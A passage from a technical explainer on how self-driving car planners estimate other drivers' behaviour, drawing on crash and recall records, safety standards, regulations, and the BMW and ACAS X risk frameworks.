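Once a monitor has found an error, engineers can update the model with the new data. Suppose the original rate of 0.4% came from 4 failures to slow in 1,000 approaches, and the fleet then records 12 in another 1,000. If conditions haven't changed, the combined estimate is 16 in 2,000, or 0.8%, and the planner stops entering the gap. If a new road layout caused the increase, engineers should give the old data less weight or none.

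The fleet has to count ordinary encounters as well. Uploading only the surprises would bias the rate, as selecting clips by their outcome does.

Correcting the model can also make the planner worse in other situations. Suilen and colleagues describe *safe policy improvement*, which uses only existing data to look for a new policy that, with high confidence, performs better than the policy that collected the data. Methods for this often use the L1 sets described above. The guarantee applies to the traffic in the data, so it no longer holds if other drivers respond differently to the new policy.

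Updates also correct optimism more easily than pessimism. A car that underestimates the chance of a failed merge keeps merging and soon records failures, while a car that overestimates it waits every time and collects no evidence about how drivers respond when it merges. Recordings of people merging at the same place can supply some of that evidence, but people choose whom to merge in front of, so the recordings may not show how other drivers would respond.

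## What have failures on public roads shown?

Crashes and recalls show what can happen when a self-driving car predicts movement wrongly or prioritizes the wrong goal, which any planner can do. They can't show that MDP or POMDP planners in particular failed, because public reports rarely state whether the car used one.

Most of the evidence comes from two American agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and publishes detailed reconstructions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects recall reports. Manufacturers write these reports themselves, often explaining a software fault in two or three sentences. A recall of driverless taxis usually means a software update.

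### Collisions after wrong predictions

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The software then kept relabelling her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell from her movement that she was crossing. It generally expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane and unknown objects to stay where they were, and it made no allowance for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

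The software registered that the pedestrian was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms, and the car hit her at about 39 mph. The software's wrong prediction was only one of several causes. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the test driver's failure to watch the road while looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management.

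Uber removed the pause and changed the software to keep a road user's track when the label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It tested the new version on the sensor data recorded in the crash. The software identified a pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This open-loop test is good evidence that the new software would have handled that situation, but it doesn't measure how often the car would now brake for people who aren't going to cross.

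On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco at low speed. According to Cruise's recall report, the car had detected both halves of the bus before the rear half hid the front one. The software accounted for the bus bending in the middle, and predicted that the rear would follow the path it expected the front to take. When the bus slowed, the car relied on that prediction instead of on the rear half, which was in plain view, and it braked too late. This was almost the reverse of the error made by Uber's software, which had discarded useful history instead of relying on it too much.

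Cruise reported that it tested an update and installed it on all 300 cars within two days of the crash. That was enough time to simulate thousands of encounters with buses, but too little to test the update in many real ones.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within a few minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup, which faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. After the first car hit it, the tow truck drove on, and the second car hit it too. Waymo reported that its software mispredicted the pickup's path because the pickup pointed in a different direction from the tow truck. Waymo said that it tested and validated a fix before installing it between 20 December and 12 January, and it recalled the software on 444 vehicles in February 2024. Two cars running the same model can easily make the same mistake, so an engineer can't count the collisions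 as two independent failures.

### A new predictor and an old rule

The clearest account of how a prediction can make a planner choose the wrong action comes from a case with no collision. Waymo designed its cars to avoid delaying priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature caused no known problems around stopped school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, after the release, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

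This can happen even if the predictor and the rule each look fine on their own. Waymo hasn't published the accuracy of the old and new predictions, and the new method may well have been better on average. If so, an open-loop score over all traffic would have improved with the August release. The fault appears only when the complete software decides what to do at a stopped school bus, so the useful test is to run many such stops through each new release and compare its decisions with the previous release's.

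Waymo found the problem through incidents on the road. The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past its stop arm. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and traced it to the release. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. As Waymo describes it, the update corrects this priority but not the prediction, so the cars may still wrongly predict that they are blocking a bus, but this should no longer make them move.

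Police and school districts had also noticed the fault, and Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October, it knew of one incident in Atlanta. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency judged that there had likely been earlier ones.

### Floods, cones and a hidden police officer

Waymo's recalls in 2026 concerned hazards the car should have stopped for. On 20 April, an empty car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, during extreme weather. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

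The car had detected the water. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank, and several different errors would have produced the same behavior. The software may have underestimated the depth, penalized entering water too little, or penalized stopping in a fast lane too much. Suppose that stopping carries a penalty of 20 points and driving into deep water carries a penalty of 1,000. The car drives on if it estimates the chance of deep water at less than 2%. If the engineers had set the deep-water penalty at 100, the car would also drive on at an estimated chance of 10%.

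Waymo's interim remedy, which doesn't depend on the answer, was to use weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, shows that Waymo still had to provide a final remedy. The interim limits may also have been too loose. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

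The June recall of 3,871 vehicles followed 13 entries into closed freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo attributes the May entries to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" to failing to recognise the construction zone. It doesn't identify the other hazards.

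Waymo's update improves recognition of construction zones, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may already be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help more when a car enters one anyway.

| Case | Perception | Prediction | Priority | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | No fault reported | A new method triggered the fault | Clearing the way outranked staying stopped | No change reported |
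| Flooded road | Detected the water | No fault reported | Possible cause | Tightened as an interim fix |
| Phoenix ramps | Missed the closure signs | No fault reported | No fault reported for these entries | Tightened afterwards |
| Bay Area cones | Possible cause | No fault reported | Possible cause | Tightened afterwards |

If a company's account of a failure doesn't mention prediction, that is weak evidence that prediction worked, because the company decides how much to explain. A car that fails to see a lane closure will also mispredict what the workers and vehicles behind the cones are about to do.

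One fault from 2026 doesn't fit well in any of the four columns. In May, a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. After they passed, the car drove on without a new signal and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a summary of the recall report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, gives Waymo's explanation that the software didn't fully retain the officer's order while the officer was out of sight.

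In an MDP or POMDP, this would be an error in the state, which has to include the officer's order for as long as it applies. Better estimates of how officers or drivers behave wouldn't help a planner whose state no longer included the order.

In January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The child had minor injuries. The crash resembles the earlier example of a pedestrian behind a parked van. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation, but investigators have not yet established whether the car should have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

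### What happened after the fixes

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, for Waymo's school-bus update. The query is numbered RQ26006, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query* in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency opened it because "a majority of incidents" came after Waymo had finished installing the fix, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

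According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, the Austin school district knew by 5 December 2025 of 20 cases in which a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus, and a district spokesman said the 20th citation came after the fix.

At least one later case had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children, and it prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update may have worked as Waymo intended in this encounter, even though the car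 passed the bus.

Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so the fix didn't end the problem. The rate of incidents may still have fallen, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose the cars drove for nine school weeks before the fix and 36 after it. If the weekly rate fell by two thirds, there would still be a third more incidents after the fix than before it. A larger fleet would add more. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of stopped school buses the cars met in each period, as well as the number they passed.

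Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but it also doesn't establish that its cars no longer pass school buses illegally, because schools close for the summer and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

A period without citations also has to be fairly long to be good evidence that the update worked. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the original fault fell within 51 days, or about one every four days. If the update had only halved that rate, there would still be about a 19% chance of two weeks without a citation. To rule out a rate at least half as high as the old one with 95% confidence, an engineer would need nearly four weeks without a citation. Ruling out a rate at least a tenth as high would take more than four months. These figures assume that the amount of driving around school buses stays the same and that the events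 are independent.

Testing on old recordings can't replace this waiting. Engineers design a repair around the incidents they already know about, so the repaired software will normally pass when they replay those incidents. The repaired car can also get into situations that the old software never reached, which the recordings don't include. For example, a car that now stays stopped for longer sends more requests to remote staff and depends more on their answers.

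The construction-zone remedy also failed to prevent further incidents. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. Tiền Phong, citing the later recall filing, reports that eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened the operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a coned-off work zone on 9 November.

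That makes 11 entries in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days before the June recall. We can't tell from these counts whether the rate improved, because Waymo hasn't published how many freeway miles its cars drove or how many closures they met in either period. In both periods, several cars made the same mistake on the same day, so the totals overstate the number of independent failures.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". It cited three cars that had entered a closed part of Route 101 on 5 November, and a car that tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes an officer swerving in front of that car to slow it down. Waymo then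 stopped driverless freeway trips in its other cities.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one involving closed freeway lanes and the other involving traffic officers' signals. Each covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo had finished the update for officers' signals on 6 November but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

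### Crash rates and component faults

The fleet that had these failures appears to crash much less often than human drivers do. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, safety researchers at Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Such crashes are rare, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%. Crashes that injured a pedestrian were 92% less frequent.

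Waymo has since published figures for longer distances, such as the 91% reduction in serious-injury crashes quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NPR adds that analyses by two technology publications support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, although the number of its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. None of these later figures comes from a peer-reviewed study. The 2025 comparison is limited too, because it covers ordinary streets but not freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened.

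A low crash rate is the best available evidence about what the public cares about most, but it provides very little evidence about any single part of the software. The school-bus fault, for example, led to 12 citations in 51 days. At two million miles a week, the cars drove about 15 million miles in that time, or 1.2 million miles per citation. None of those incidents involved a collision, so an engineer who looked only at crashes would have seen no difference between the faulty release and the one before it.

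An average crash rate can hide even a fault that causes crashes. Suppose a car has 80% fewer injury crashes than a human driver on ordinary roads but 20 times as many per mile in construction zones, and that construction zones make up one mile in 1,000. Overall, it would still have 78% fewer injury crashes, which is an excellent result, but people working in construction zones would be in much more danger.

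Other parts of the system also hide a component's errors. Waymo said its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing school buses, so a wrong priority led to an illegal manoeuvre but no known injury. Other drivers brake, remote staff step in, and operating limits keep the car out of places it handles badly. A crash rate measures the combined effect of the component and these safeguards. If Waymo moves its cars onto faster roads, where there is less time to correct an error, the same predictor could produce a different crash rate.

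Conversely, a faulty component doesn't show that the whole car is more dangerous than a human driver. In the Austin incident of 12 January, five vehicles besides Waymo's passed the same stopped bus.

Crash rates also combine many versions of the software. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about seven weeks and roughly 14 million miles before the repair began. The peer-reviewed study covered four times that distance, and its estimate of the reduction in serious-injury crashes still ranged from 39% to 99%. A release is usually replaced before engineers can tell from its crashes whether it is better or worse than the previous one, so they have to look for errors in its predictions and decisions directly.

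## Which standards and regulations ask for this evidence?

Standards and laws for self-driving cars mostly require a manufacturer to look for hazards, test the car and justify the risk that remains. None sets a numerical tolerance for a behaviour probability, such as the chance that another driver will yield, or for a reward weight, such as the penalty for a collision. In practice, the manufacturer decides how accurate the planner's numbers must be.

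### Voluntary standards

None of these seven standards binds anyone by itself, though regulators may accept compliance as evidence and customers can demand it in a contract.

| Standard | Edition | What it covers in a planner |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in the hardware and software that store or calculate the numbers |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards without a fault, such as a wrong assumption about drivers |
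| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Data, training and testing of learned components, such as a predictor |
| ISO 34502 | First, 2022 | Choice of test scenarios for motorways and similar roads |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Design and validation of the whole driving system |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety case, including its arguments about prediction and planning |
| IEEE 2846 | First, 2022 | Assumptions about how other road users may move |

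The first two standards cover different errors in the gap example. Suppose the engineers specify a 0.4% chance that the approaching driver won't slow, but a programming error makes the planner use 0.04%. This is a fault, so ISO 26262 applies. The standard grades a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it, and a higher grade requires more rigorous development. If the planner correctly uses 0.4% but the true rate is 2%, nothing has malfunctioned. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, an account of BMW's safety work, that ISO 26262 assumes the specified behaviour is safe and covers only departures from it.

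The wrong 0.4% therefore falls under ISO 21448, which requires criteria for acceptable risk and covers tests of the planning algorithm as well as of the sensors. Werling and colleagues object that the standard suggests breaking the whole car's risk target down into targets for its components but is vague about how. An engineer needs that step to derive a tolerable error in q, the probability that a driver fails to slow, from an acceptable crash rate.

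ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to machine learning. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that engineers already have a performance target for each learned component, so it also omits the step of setting one. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning a neural network changes its weights and makes any earlier proof of its safety obsolete, so a manufacturer that retrains its predictor has to validate it again. They also complained that automotive standards paid less attention to data than general AI standards did, but they wrote just before ISO/PAS 8800 came out.

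Under ISO 34502, the car should avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and that a competent, careful driver could prevent. To decide which cut-ins are foreseeable, engineers need to know how often and how sharply drivers cut in. If they take these figures from the same recordings they used to fit the transition model, a behaviour missing from the recordings will be missing from both the planner and its tests.

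IEEE 2846 is the standard that comes closest to covering how a planner models other road users. For common situations, it lists the quantities about which a safety model must make an assumption, such as how hard the car in front might brake or how fast a hidden pedestrian might emerge. It doesn't prescribe values for these quantities, which the developers of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety wanted regulators to set.

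UL 4600 centers on the safety case, and ISO/TS 5083 gives broader guidance on developing and validating an automated driving system. Neither sets a minimum accuracy for predictions.

Liu and colleagues, whose simulated test of Autoware was discussed earlier, argue that ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 34502 and UL 4600 all concentrate on the vehicle's own functions and neglect its effect on surrounding traffic. They want an outside body to test each car's behaviour without access to its software. Such a test could catch a car whose hard braking causes crashes behind it, but it would be less useful for finding a wrong q, because other drivers and the safety layer can hide the error.

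### Laws in late 2026

The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It approved two sets because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is also for countries outside that system, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

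| Law | Status in late 2026 | Does it bind manufacturers? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Countries can object until the end of January 2027 | Not yet |
| GTR No. 26 | Approved in June 2026 | Only where a country puts it into national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Yes, for approval of fully automated vehicles |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; government aims for full implementation in the second half of 2027 | Not yet for authorisation |
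| US federal rules | No performance standard for driving software | Yes, for crash reports and recalls |

The United Nations (2026) started the objection period for Regulation No. 185 with a notice dated 30 July. The regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the vehicles covered by the regulation include cars, buses and trucks.

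The GTR's main requirement is a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes the other requirements: a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, tests on tracks, roads and in simulation, monitoring after release, and a data recorder. The manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is not "unreasonable". The draft requires that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no quantitative performance requirements. Its drafters chose this approach deliberately. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, explained at a March meeting summarised by GlobalAutoRegs that the two texts rely more on safety management than on strict tests.

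A safety case gives an approval authority a reason to ask about q, but no rule tells the authority what answer to accept.

EU law is more specific about tests. The European Commission (2022) adopted the base regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Manufacturers using the scheme for driverless vehicles could register at most 1,500 of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit, beginning with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. In one of its tests, another vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time as the self-parking car, which must respect the right of way. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. Passing shows that the car yielded once in a staged encounter, which is almost no evidence about a probability of 0.4%.

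In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles and to authorise only vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The Act itself has no formula for judging a prediction model.

American federal rules cover the planner mostly after something has gone wrong. Manufacturers must report certain crashes and recall vehicles with safety defects. In March, NHTSA (2026) proposed extending the reporting requirement for three years in a streamlined form. NHTSA has also studied how to adapt 81 existing vehicle standards to automated vehicles. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked the public whether the UN draft was technically sound and how it would fit with American standards. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the UN text into its own rules, which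 must be specific and objective. A bill introduced in Congress in February would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

### When is a simulator credible?

Much of a manufacturer's evidence will come from simulation, so regulators want to know whether the simulator resembles the real world. The EU regulation has principles for assessing this, and the UN's new rules include criteria for judging virtual tools. The UN has similar principles for driver-assistance systems, in which the driver stays responsible for the car.

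The EU principles come down to five properties:

- capability, meaning what the simulator can represent and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy, or how closely its results match real measurements
- correctness of its data and algorithms
- usability, including the training of the people who run it
- fitness for the particular purpose

The manufacturer has to document the simulator's assumptions and limits, compare its output with physical tests, and analyse how uncertainty in the inputs affects the results. It also has to choose how to measure agreement between the simulation and the tests. No general rule sets how close the simulated yielding rate must be to the real one.

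These requirements apply to the simulator that tests the car, and don't directly cover the model the planner uses to predict the next few seconds of traffic. A manufacturer could use the same driver model in both. If that model assumes that 0.4% of drivers fail to slow, the planner's choices will look right in testing even if the true rate is 2%. An assessor should therefore ask where the simulator's driver model came from.

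Agreement on one measure also doesn't establish agreement on another. Track tests may confirm that a simulator reproduces the car's stopping distance to within a few centimetres, even though its simulated drivers make room for merging cars far too readily. That simulator would be credible for testing emergency braking behind a stationary truck but not for testing merges.

### Which human driver?

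The UN, EU and UK rules all compare the car with a human driver. The UN texts use a "competent and careful" driver as the benchmark. The UK principles must aim to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" drivers, and roads safer overall. In the EU, manufacturers set their acceptance criteria using any available data on accidents, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the technology.

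A proposed guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. The manufacturer explains how it has applied the concept and may combine several methods, with none preferred. The manufacturer can compare the car with a modelled reference driver or with particular kinds of good behaviour. Data about real drivers need to be suitably selected and processed.

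Whether a car passes can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose everyone drives the same distance and a fifth of drivers cause 60% of crashes. The other four fifths then crash at half the average rate. A car that crashes 20% less often per mile than the average driver would still crash 60% more often than those safer drivers.

The guidance for UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways, gives a numerical example of a reference driver. When a car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g after a further 0.6 seconds. At 60 km/h, the driver travels 19 metres before starting to brake. The guidance uses this model to separate cut-ins that a careful person could handle from those that nobody could. The model describes how the driver behind reacts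 to a danger. It doesn't estimate how likely an approaching driver is to make room for a merging car, so it can't serve as a benchmark for q.

### Who has to choose a tolerance?

Regulations do contain numbers for how other drivers should be able to respond. UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, covers lane changes that the car makes under a driver's supervision. The car may start only if the vehicle approaching in the next lane is at least this far behind:

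d = (v_r − v) × 0.4 + (v_r − v)² / (2 × 3) + v × 1

Here v is the car's speed and v_r is the speed of the approaching vehicle. The formula assumes that the approaching driver begins to brake after 0.4 seconds, at 3 m/s², and ends up one second behind the car. At 25 m/s, with a vehicle approaching at 30 m/s, the distance is 2 + 4.2 + 25, or about 31 metres. The formula treats this braking as certain. The extra second gives some protection if the driver doesn't slow, but nobody calculated it from a probability.

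ISO 26262 also sets numerical targets, but they apply to random hardware failures. The target for its highest grade is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

The EU regulation contains the most useful starting point for a planner. A footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative risk criterion for the whole driving system, and lets manufacturers justify another measure. Engineers still have to divide that risk among all the ways the car could kill someone. Suppose they allow merges 1% of it, or one death per billion hours, and the car enters two gaps an hour. As before, a tenth of the drivers who fail to slow collide with it, and one collision in 1,000 is fatal. The tolerable share of drivers who fail to slow is then

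10⁻⁹ / (2 × 0.1 × 0.001) = 0.000005

or one in 200,000. The reward function in the gap example accepts one in 200. If the engineers allowed merges 10% of the total risk, the limit would be one in 20,000. Nothing in the regulation determines that share.

The reward weights raise the same problem, because a manufacturer could satisfy the crash target with either a small collision penalty and strict operating limits or a large penalty and fewer limits. In Europe, the manufacturer has to persuade an approval authority that its choice is acceptable. The UK's scheme will give that role to the government. In the United States, the manufacturer decides before release, and NHTSA can intervene if it later finds a defect.

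### A safety case for yielding probabilities

One branch of a safety case might claim that "the planner's yielding probabilities are adequate for this operational design domain". The claim first needs a definition of "adequate". Here, it means that fewer than one approaching driver in 200,000 fails to slow, counting only the gaps the planner chooses to enter. The domain is main roads in one city, at up to 60 km/h, in daylight and without snow.

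The evidence supports smaller claims, and each claim has possible *defeaters*, which are reasons the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The tolerance matches the acceptable risk | The calculation from deaths per hour to one in 200,000 | The car enters more than two gaps an hour, or collisions are more severe |
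| The recordings represent the domain | Encounters counted by road, speed and weather; measured tracking errors | Engineers selected clips by what happened in them |
| Few drivers fail to slow in the gaps the planner would enter | Counts on roads and dates not used to fit the model | Too few encounters to confirm such a low rate |
| Drivers respond to this car as predicted | Track trials and random choices between safe manoeuvres | People in the recordings merged mainly ahead of willing drivers |
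| The planner uses the probabilities correctly | Tests with simulated drivers of known types; software checks | The belief filter counts near-identical frames as independent evidence |
| The claim stays true after release | Fleet counts of all gaps entered, including uneventful ones | A retrained predictor, or roadworks that change how people drive |

The argument also depends on assumptions that these tests don't cover, including the one-in-ten chance of a collision and the one-in-1,000 chance of a death. An assessor would want separate evidence for both.

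The third row is the hardest. As calculated earlier, confirming a limit of one in 200,000 would take about 600,000 encounters without a failure. A team with 6,000 failure-free encounters could show only that the rate is probably below one in 2,000, so it shouldn't declare the claim true just because it found no failures.

The team could change the claim instead. If a separate emergency brake prevents 99% of the collisions that would follow when a driver fails to slow, the tolerable rate of failures rises from one in 200,000 to one in 2,000, and 6,000 encounters are enough. But the team then needs evidence for the 99% figure and has to show that the brake doesn't fail for the same reason as the prediction. If the perception software misses the approaching car, neither the planner nor a brake that uses the same detections will react to it.

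A team can remove other defeaters by narrowing the domain. If it has no recordings from heavy rain, it can keep the car from merging in heavy rain until it has some.

### BMW's calculation of residual risk

Werling and colleagues developed a more quantitative framework for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. The framework is meant to propagate uncertainty about each component into an estimate of how often people will be hurt. They report that it supported the system's development, release and regulatory approval.

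The framework distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, represents both as probabilities, and includes both in the final risk. The first is largely chance, such as whether the next driver slows. The second comes from what the engineers don't fully know, such as how often drivers fail to slow, and more data can reduce it.

One of its examples uses three sensors, with the car braking for a pedestrian if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. For k misses in n encounters, a simple Bayesian estimate of the miss rate is

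(k + 1) / (n + 2)

which gives 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing the whole system as a sealed box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. Werling and colleagues call the reliance on such whole-vehicle testing the "Approval Trap". Liu and colleagues, by contrast, want outside testers to treat the car as a sealed box so that the test is fair to every manufacturer.

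The saving disappears if the sensors fail together. If fog blinded two of them at once in one of every 10,000 encounters, the system would miss pedestrians about ten times as often as a calculation that assumes independent failures predicts. The framework therefore uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that shows which quantities influence which others and gives each a probability distribution. Engineers draw random scenes from the network, simulate the car's response and add up the injuries.

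For brief events, the basic calculation is

injury rate = rate of the scenario × chance of dangerous behaviour × chance of a collision × chance of injury

The result must be lower than the human injury rate by a chosen safety factor at each of three severity levels. In the framework's invented example, manual drivers suffer 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours.

The yielding example shows how this differs from a written argument alone. Suppose 4 of 1,000 drivers failed to slow. The Bayesian estimate is 5/1,002, or 0.499%, so the reward function narrowly favours entering the gap. With two gaps an hour, a 10% chance of a collision and a 1% chance that a collision causes a severe or fatal injury, the injury rate is

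2 × 0.00499 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001 per hour

That is about 67 times the human rate in BMW's example. The planner's choice scores well under its own reward but fails the risk criterion.

A brake that prevented 99% of the collisions would reduce the injury rate to two thirds of the human figure. But suppose half of the failures to slow happen on slippery roads, where the brake prevents only 80% of collisions. It would then let through 10.5% of the collisions overall instead of 1%, and the injury rate would be about seven times the human figure. A safety case can list slippery roads as a defeater, but a calculation like this shows how much they matter.

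To find such shared causes, the BMW team varies several conditions at once. In a demonstration with artificial data, changing one factor at a time over 100 experiments missed the effect of another vehicle's angle on how far away a sensor detected it, because the effect happened to cancel out at low speed. Testing every combination of four factors in 96 experiments revealed the effect. Yielding could also depend on a combination of conditions. For instance, rain might affect drivers only a little in slow traffic but a lot in fast traffic.

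The tolerance still depends on the manufacturer's judgment under this framework, because the manufacturer picks the safety factor. The comparison also leaves out crashes caused by other people's misconduct that the car couldn't prevent. The result could change considerably depending on whether that category includes crashes caused by a driver who speeds up to close a gap. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no method that can guarantee a complete list of hazards. BMW's system keeps to its lane in slow traffic, so its approval doesn't show that the method would work for a planner that negotiates merges in a city.

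### The aviation precedent

Aviation regulators have already approved a safety system derived from an MDP, called ACAS X. It warns pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close and tells them to climb, descend or stay within a vertical speed limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored it as a successor to TCAS II, whose hand-written rules had become hard to modify.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the method. The basic model needs only five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are close horizontally, and the current instruction to the pilot. The transition model adds random vertical accelerations and allows for a delay before the pilot responds. The reward model penalizes near collisions most, but it also penalizes alerts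 and instructions that reverse an earlier one.

A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach and stores the expected cost of every instruction in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current state, averages the stored costs over the plausible states, and picks the instruction with the lowest average. Vec-QMDP uses the same method, called the QMDP approximation, for cars.

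The developers tested the table against separate *encounter models* as well as the simple model that produced it. Lincoln Laboratory built the encounter models from recordings by more than 100 radars across the United States, and they describe how aircraft actually climb, turn and change speed when they come near each other. Simulating large numbers of encounters with and without the system gives a *risk ratio*, the chance of a near collision with the system divided by the chance without it. If 100 simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system and 10 do with it, including any that the system causes, the ratio is 0.1.

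Engineers used the same simulations to set the costs. They changed the costs, recalculated the table, and compared near collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversed instructions with the figures for TCAS II. Pilots and air traffic experts could judge those results without having to put a number on how bad an alert was relative to a collision. Engineers could set a road planner's reward weights in a similar way, provided that the simulated traffic was realistic.

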